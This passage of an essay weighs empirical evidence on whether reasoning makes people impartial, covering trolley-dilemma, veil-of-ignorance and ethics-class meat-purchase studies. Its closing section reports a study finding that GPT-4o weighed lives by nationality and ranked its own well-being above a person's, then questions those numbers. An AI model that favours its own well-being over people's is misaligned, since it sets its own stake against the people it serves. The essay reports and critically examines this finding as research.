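In his 2011 afterword, Singer cited brain-imaging experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene. Participants considered whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Most said no. The minority who said yes showed more activity in parts of the brain associated with deliberate thought, which Singer took as a sign that reasoning can overcome an emotional reaction.

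However, people who would push the stranger don't necessarily care about everyone equally. Someone who cared about nobody would have little objection to pushing him. *Sidetracked by trolleys* collects evidence that ordinary people approve of such sacrifices more readily when they themselves would benefit. Their answers also depend on whether the people involved are foreigners or compatriots, strangers or relatives. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* tested whether these answers were linked to clearer signs of impartiality, such as concern for distant strangers and willingness to sacrifice oneself. The results were evidence against interpreting the answers as impartial.

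A better measure is what *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* calls impartial beneficence, the view that we must give distant strangers as much moral weight as our closest relatives. This is very close to setting *w* at 1. In *Priming Intuition Disfavors Instrumental Harm but not Impartial Beneficence*, Capraro, Everett and Earp (2019) ran three studies in which they prompted 970 people to rely on either intuition or deliberation. People prompted to use intuition were less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, but no less impartial than those prompted to deliberate.

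This is weak evidence against Singer, who would expect deliberation to make people more impartial, because his theory is about the effects of generations of public argument rather than a brief prompt.

### Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance

Other experiments use a much stronger prompt. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in it. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, asked people to think about a dilemma as if they might be anyone affected by it. The participants then faced the ordinary version, in which they knew who they were.

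Across seven experiments with 6,261 participants, those who had done the exercise more often chose the option that did the most good overall. This held for a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars, and a choice between a more and a less effective charity for a real donation. Simply taking another person's perspective didn't explain the effect.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* reports five studies, with 2,508 participants, in which people chose a principle for an AI assistant that helps the members of a group. Those who didn't know their own position in the group were more likely than those who did to tell the assistant to put the worst-off first. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position, when they had a selfish motive to change it.

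So people can carry impartial thinking into choices where they know who they are. But the experimenters supplied the impartiality, much as Harsanyi did when he gave his observer an equal chance of being anyone. The studies don't show that good reasoners would do the exercise on their own.

### Ethics classes and campus lunches

Philosophy classes are closer to what Singer had in mind, because students have to defend their views to one another. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,143 students at a Californian university into two groups. One group read and discussed an article against eating meat, and the other an article by Singer on giving to charity. Singer and Cokelet expected the first group to buy substantially less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

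Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. The team also had 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Because all the teaching assistants in the meat group were vegetarians, and many students had watched an optional film about factory farms, the team repeated the study with changes. In the second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), the assistants had a variety of diets and only half the students saw a film.

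Economists at another college, Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, ran a similar experiment using a talk about climate and health. The table shows the share of purchases that contained meat:

| Study | Students with food records | Before | After | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues, first study | 495 | 52% | 45% | 52% before and after |
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues, second study | 339 | 51% | 42% | No change |
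| Jalil and colleagues | 215 | 58% | 54% | 65–67% throughout |

(The first two rows cover purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out small snacks. The third covers lunches and dinners.)

The effect is probably real, since three studies found results in the same direction, but each study has weaknesses. In the second, for example, the comparison group was students who hadn't enrolled in the courses. In the first, the researchers also gave students vouchers for a campus restaurant, but only a third used them, and in both groups about 10 percent of those who did chose a meatless meal. It is also unclear how long the change lasts. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say the effect of the climate talk faded within a year, but Jalil's team later reported lower meat purchases over three years.

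The change in the first study came mostly from many students buying slightly less meat. Only one student seems to have become a vegetarian. Students' beliefs also poorly predicted their purchases, with a correlation of only −0.13 between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat.

These results show that argument can change conduct, but they are much weaker evidence that it makes people more impartial. The article on meat argues that enjoying the taste doesn't justify enormous suffering. A student could accept that and still give an animal's suffering only a small fraction of the weight she gives her own. She might also have already cared about animals and changed her conduct because she learned how farms treat them.

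In the charity article, Singer argued that spending on luxuries is wrong when the money could save a stranger's life, which is closer to a demand for impartiality. Yet the students who read it were less inclined than the others to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries. The difference was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and they may only have learned to count more things as luxuries. The study didn't measure how much they donated.

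Years of studying ethics don't seem to help much either. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, professional ethicists behaved no better than other professors on a long list of measures, including charitable giving, donating blood and returning library books. Their behavior, like that of the Buddhist monastics who kept the medicine despite denying the self, suggests that people can know an argument well without living by it.

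### Consistency and impartiality in language models

Researchers can also test this question in language models by giving thousands of choices to models of varying ability. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked how well a single set of utilities could explain their answers. Larger models had more consistent preferences, with fewer cycles. But GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did not weigh lives equally. By the team's estimate, it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

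A consistent agent can have unequal weights, since the usual conditions on preference allow any weights. But there are reasons to doubt these particular numbers. A model that has to pick one of two options can't rate them as equally good. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that small changes in how researchers ask such questions can greatly alter the preferences a model appears to have.

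The ratio of ten to one may also exaggerate the favouritism. The team estimated these ratios from curves on which each tenfold increase in the number of lives adds the same amount of utility. Suppose that saving ten times as many people adds only 0.2, and that the model's preference for Japan also adds 0.2. One Japanese life then comes out equal to ten American lives. The preference is slight, and the ratio is large mainly because the model barely responds to the number of lives, which would be a separate fault from favouritism.

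Finding that one model values some lives more than others also cannot show whether models become more or less impartial as their preferences become more consistent. To find out, researchers would have to compare many models and give them the option of answering that two lives count equally. They would also have to account for training, because a company can train a model to give that answer regardless of how consistent its preferences are.
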